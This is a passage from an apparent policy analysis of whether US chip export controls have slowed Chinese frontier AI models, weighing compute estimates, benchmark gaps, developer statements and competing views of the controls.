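The gap in new supply was already large by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice ChinaTalk's 2.8 million for all of China. Anthropic alone plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute in the coming years (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Such plans can fail, and Chinese factories may produce far more by 2030. But a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model to do AI research, so an early lead in compute may grow by itself.

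### What to look for

The controls bind if Chinese developers would use many more chips given unrestricted access at normal prices. If they do bind, several things should look different than they would if the controls had little effect.

| What to watch | If the controls bind | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Price of Nvidia servers in China | Well above the price abroad | Close to the price abroad |
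| Largest Chinese training runs | Grow more slowly than American ones | Keep pace, or stay small although chips are available |
| Time between major models | Grows after the November rule, most of all for companies that rent abroad | Changes no more for companies that rent than for those that own |
| Service to users | Usage caps and higher prices | Few caps, and some chips standing idle |
| Choice of chips for training | Developers use Chinese chips despite the extra work | Developers mostly use Nvidia's |

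Some of these signs have other possible causes. Beijing's import limits also raise prices and push developers toward Huawei, and American companies also cap usage when a product is popular. The most informative comparison is probably between Chinese companies. DeepSeek says it builds all its own clusters, while Moonshot appears to depend heavily on renting. Both recruit from the same universities and face the same Chinese rules, so if Moonshot slows in 2027 and DeepSeek does not, a lack of talent or data in China would be a poor explanation for the difference.

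Test scores can mislead because distillation can raise results on narrow tests much more than general ability. If compute is the constraint, Chinese models should fall furthest behind on long, varied tasks and on new tests that their developers could not prepare for. The gap should also widen a year or more after chip supplies diverge. Several years of Chinese models matching American ones with a tenth of the compute would refute the idea that compute is the constraint, but a single strong model would not, particularly if its developer trained it on old stock or rented chips.

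## Whether Chinese frontier models have been held back

For most of 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly six to nine months behind the best American ones, and on one broad index they fell further behind in November. Chinese developers have several times less compute, which could by itself cause a lag of about that length. It is harder to say how much of the lag comes from the export controls, because money, copying and Beijing's own policies also affect it.

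### Test scores over time

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. American companies have made every model at the top of the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Chinese models fell further behind in the second half of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 in July and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored no higher in December, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 in July and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 in November.

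The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar lag when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI assumed that a model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)) chance of solving a task of difficulty δ. It estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of success.

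DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 12.5 times as high, so it would succeed 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The American model with the closest score to DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Another index is more up to date. *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, put the gap at six points in April. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts it at four points in January and 18 on December 8.

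| Measure | Date | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, 154 | Qwen3-Max, 145 | 9 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 1,260 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 800 | 460 |
| Artificial Analysis, earlier version | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| Version 5 of the same index, from Huxiu | Late October 2026 | 58 | 46 | 12 |
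| Version 5 of the same index, from Huxiu | December 8, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | MiniMax-M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

Part of the jump between April and October comes from a change in the index. Version 5 gives more weight to tests whose questions or answers are not public, and four long, complicated tasks make up 55 percent of the score. In a test of independent research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 percent. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points within version 5, as the best American score rose by seven points in about six weeks and the best Chinese score rose by one.

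Three Chinese models were in the top ten in January. In December, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max was 15th, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 was 16th with 42 points, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was outside the top twenty.

If models on both sides are improving faster than before, the gap in points can grow while the lag in months stays the same. So the 18-point gap does not show that China is three times as far behind as in April. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months, only slightly more than the eight months in the government's April test.

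The lag also depends on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares closed models with those that anyone can download, and the best downloadable models are mostly Chinese. In cybersecurity, the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that the gap was somewhat longer on simulated attacks that take many steps.

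Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 32 percent on one difficult test of exploiting software flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so their scores measure what the models can do without the restrictions the public faces.

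### Why the scores can mislead

A developer that reports its own results can choose tests on which its model does well. The tests DeepSeek chose put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent, three points below GPT-5.5. On a private software test that CAISI built, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had fixed its set of tests before it saw how DeepSeek's model scored on them.

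Easy tests make a gap look small because the best models all score close to 100 percent. Percentage gaps can also be confusing. In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 percent.

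These numbers are compatible with a lag of several months. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was nine points behind the top score on Epoch AI's index. That gap was also only about 6 percent of the top score, but OpenAI's o3 had already passed the Chinese model's score in April.

Other problems can make the gap look too large. The US government ran every model with the same simple agent program and similar limits on how much text it could process, and a Chinese developer's own software might make its model perform better. The gap will also look larger in a comparison made just after several American releases, as in early December 2026, than in one made just after a Chinese release.

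All these measures cover only released models. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models is probably larger than the public scores show. Chinese companies may be withholding some models too.

### Compute and the largest training runs

About 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, a ratio of seven to one. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay in Freedom Frequency, gives the same ratio and puts China six to nine months behind. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting those chips lowers the ratio to about five to one.

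Differences between individual developers can be much larger. Huxiu cites an estimate by the Center for Technology & Statecraft that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have compute equal to 1.8 million B300s at the end of 2026. That is five times as much as ByteDance's AI research division will have and at least 36 times as much as DeepSeek. DeepSeek would then have the equivalent of at most 50,000 B300s for all its work. Its founder thought it would need about that many just to develop one model as large as the largest American ones, not counting research.

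The estimates of training runs below, from Epoch AI, stop around the beginning of 2026. Many are uncertain because developers keep the figures secret.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative |
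| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Confident |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely |

If these estimates are right, Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation as Qwen3-Max, which took less than GPT-4 had two and a half years earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking took only a quarter more than DeepSeek-V3. One would expect such slow growth if chips were scarce.

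A larger training run does not reliably produce a better model, and methods and data evidently matter a great deal. Grok 4 scored only two points more than Qwen3-Max on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the training computation.

### What Chinese developers say

Some statements about shortages come from people who had little to gain by exaggerating. Liang Wenfeng, who was not looking for investors at the time, told a Chinese business publication in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, from December 2025, says the model knows less about the world than its closed rivals because it was trained with less compute. A developer would rather blame chips than its own methods, but the explanation is plausible, since larger training runs generally give a model more factual knowledge.

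Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's resources. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent or less.

Tencent's statements about its chip supply changed during 2025. In May, after the US government stopped H20 sales, its president, Martin Lau, reassured investors that the company had enough advanced chips to train several more generations of models. In November, Tencent, which had promised to invest heavily in AI, said it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because of the supply of AI chips. Both statements could be true if Tencent had enough chips for training but too few for its customers.

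David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who supports the controls, writes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other companies have said publicly that their access to computing power is limited. They have a reason to restrain their complaints, which could embarrass Beijing as it campaigns for self-sufficiency.

Huawei's chips have not yet proved an adequate substitute for US chips in training frontier models. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips had delayed its next model. Z.ai says it trained GLM-Image, an image generator from January 2026, entirely on Huawei hardware. Training on Huawei's Ascend chips is therefore possible, but training a frontier language model is a much larger job.

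Most of the expected signs of a shortage have appeared, including high server prices, caps on free use and efforts to adapt software to Huawei's chips, but each could have another cause. It is too early to tell whether the November rule is lengthening the time between major models.

### How long a lag the compute gap could cause

By a rough calculation, a developer with a seventh of its rival's compute would be a little over nine months behind. This assumes that developers on both sides quadruple their compute every year, and that better methods, which spread quickly to everyone, cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds a year. Each developer's effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, so the one with less compute takes ln 7 / ln 12 years, or about 0.78 years, to reach its rival's present position.

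That is at the upper end of the observed lag. With a ratio of five to one, the lag would be just under eight months. For a developer with a thirty-sixth of the compute, it would be 17 months, twice DeepSeek's lag in April 2026. The calculation is crude, since a shortage of compute also slows the invention of new methods, and distillation helps developers who are behind. But it shows that a lag of this size can arise without bad engineering or a lack of talent.

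The effect of the controls depends on how many chips China would have had without them. If Chinese companies would have had a third of America's compute, their lag would have been about five months instead of nine, so the controls would account for about four months of it. If lack of money would have limited them to a fifth of America's compute anyway, the controls would account for less than two months. If they would have matched American spending, the controls would account for the whole lag. Nobody can observe which is right, but the orders placed by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent suggest that those companies, at least, could have paid for many more chips.

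### Money, talent, copying and Beijing

Private investment in AI is 23 times as high in the United States as in China, at $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion, according to The Next Web. Such figures mostly cover money that investors put into companies, so they miss much of what ByteDance and Alibaba spend out of their own revenue. A lack of money therefore explains a start-up's lag better than it explains theirs. The chip shortage can also cause a lack of money, because a developer that cannot serve many customers earns less.

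A lack of researchers is a less convincing explanation. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Wang says many of them move to the United States, partly for the pay and partly for access to more compute. If so, the controls may also lead some researchers to leave China by limiting the compute available there.

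Copying from American models narrows the gap, so it can hide the effect of a chip shortage. A House Homeland Security Committee report (November 2026) finds that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire notes that Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests copying, but a model could also pick up the habit from the many Claude conversations on the public internet. Osmonbekov reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts consider this only part of the explanation for the narrowing gap.

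Beijing has caused part of the shortage by discouraging purchases of the H20 and holding up the H200. The lack of B200s and B300s is due to Washington, which does not let Nvidia sell them to China.

Leaks also make the effect of the controls hard to see. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. (Moonshot disputes separate filings that describe it as renting banned servers inside China.) If the White House is right, K3's success is weak evidence of how a developer would do under a well-enforced rule. Moonshot would not necessarily have broken the law, because renting such chips abroad was usually legal in July 2026.

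### Natural experiments

The halt in H20 sales in April 2025 is the closest thing to an experiment. Nvidia sold hardly any data center chips legally in China for almost a year and a half because of Washington's ban and Beijing's resistance. If those sales had been essential, Chinese models should have fallen noticeably further behind US models by mid-2026, but the gap was at or near its smallest on several measures.

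This result mainly shows how easily Chinese companies could find other sources. H20s are much better for running models than for training them, and companies had already bought a large stock. In the same period, they were renting thousands of B200s abroad, and smugglers were switching to Blackwell chips. A company that lost access to H20s could still train on chips that were several times faster.

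The period after H800 sales ended in October 2023 fits the predictions better, because the leading Chinese training runs for which estimates exist grew slowly over the next two years. But there is little to compare them with, since Chinese companies had trained few models of that size before the ban.

Moonshot, which seems to rely heavily on rented chips, had a model in 13th place in December 2026, while DeepSeek, which says it builds its own clusters, had none in the top twenty. Rented chips may have helped Moonshot, but the comparison is unfair to DeepSeek because its latest model was a small, cheap version.

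The November 2026 rule cannot have caused the gap that opened that month, because it took effect on November 19 and existing data centers have until February to get licenses. Other causes included several American releases within weeks and stronger safeguards against distillation.

American developers may also be pulling ahead because they use AI to do more of their research. Huxiu reported that the share of model development tasks at Anthropic that Claude led under human supervision rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent between February and August 2026. Such work requires a lot of inference, so if it speeds up progress, a given shortage of chips will delay China more than it used to.

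### What DeepSeek's success in 2025 showed

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. A week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed.

The export controls had failed in one respect. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes this to errors in the 2022 rule, which let Nvidia sell the H800 chips that DeepSeek used. This failure is almost no evidence of how well the later rule works, because that rule covers the H800.

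DeepSeek's later releases are better evidence. The company updated V3 and R1 throughout 2025 but took about 16 months to release V4, which was by then eight months behind on the government's tests. One would expect this from a skilled developer short of chips, although the attempt to train on Huawei's hardware probably also delayed V4.

### Three views of the controls

Supporters of tighter controls include McGuire, Feith and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. McGuire argues that China keeps its lag to six to eight months only by exploiting every way to get American technology, and that the best answer to distillation is to cut off the American compute needed for the rest of training. The Institute for Progress opposed selling China the B30A, a reduced version of the B300. It estimated that with the chip, Chinese developers could have built supercomputers as powerful as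 American ones at about 20 percent higher cost.

The compute gap supports this view more strongly than the model gap does. A growing compute shortage should have produced a growing lag in models, but there was little sign of one in the first half of 2026. McGuire himself said in July that China was not falling further behind. His explanation, that smuggling, rental and copying made up the difference, is reasonable but makes the view harder to test.

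Others think the controls slow China but have serious gaps. RAND describes a pattern of mistakes in writing and enforcing the rules, and CNAS (2025) says smuggling has eroded the American lead. By the same calculation as before, if Chinese developers lost all their smuggled and rented chips, about half of their compute, a ratio of five to one would become roughly ten to one, and their lag would grow from just under eight months to about 11. By this estimate, those chips shorten the lag by about three months, more for developers that depend on rented chips and less for those that do not. This position fits the evidence best, though it is also the easiest to fit to almost any result.

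A third group thinks the controls fail or backfire. Jensen Huang says they drive customers to Huawei. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Washington think tanks for treating advanced compute as a strategic chokepoint. Huxiu's commentary ends with the hope that being cut off will force Chinese developers to make their own breakthroughs.

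The argument that scarcity makes developers efficient is partly right. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, thinks Chinese developers became efficient largely because they had to. That month DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of the government's seven cost comparisons. By December the advantage had shrunk or reversed. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average of $1.01 per task, and GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. These are prices, not the developers' costs, and a company short of chips may charge more. Still, American companies with plenty of chips have also become efficient.

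The claim that export controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers is about the longer term, so it is not evidence that the controls have failed to slow Chinese models so far.

### The best model and wide use

A country can have the second-best model and still use AI more widely than the country with the best one. Chan says Chinese policymakers care less about reaching artificial general intelligence than about bringing AI into factories, hospitals and government services. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a congressional commission on China, describes how open models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics.

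The controls do little to stop the use of small models. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, one point below Chinese models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, according to Willison (2026). Stored at 4 bits each, its 27 billion parameters take up less than 14 gigabytes, so they fit on a good gaming card, and the rules exempt most such cards.

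The export controls do not much limit the use of Chinese models abroad, because foreign companies download the weights and run them on their own chips. A Chinese developer could therefore win many overseas customers without having the chips to serve them. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could lose ground to cheaper open ones.

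Large models such as Kimi K3 are too big for an ordinary computer and need data center chips, almost all of which are American. Services that run many AI agents for hours at a time need these chips too. If both countries had equally good models and devoted the same share of their compute to running them, a seven-to-one advantage in compute would let the United States run seven times as many copies. Parrack considers this more important than a few months' lead, because those copies can do research and work throughout the economy. On that view, counting only how many months the best Chinese model is behind understates how much the controls hold China back.
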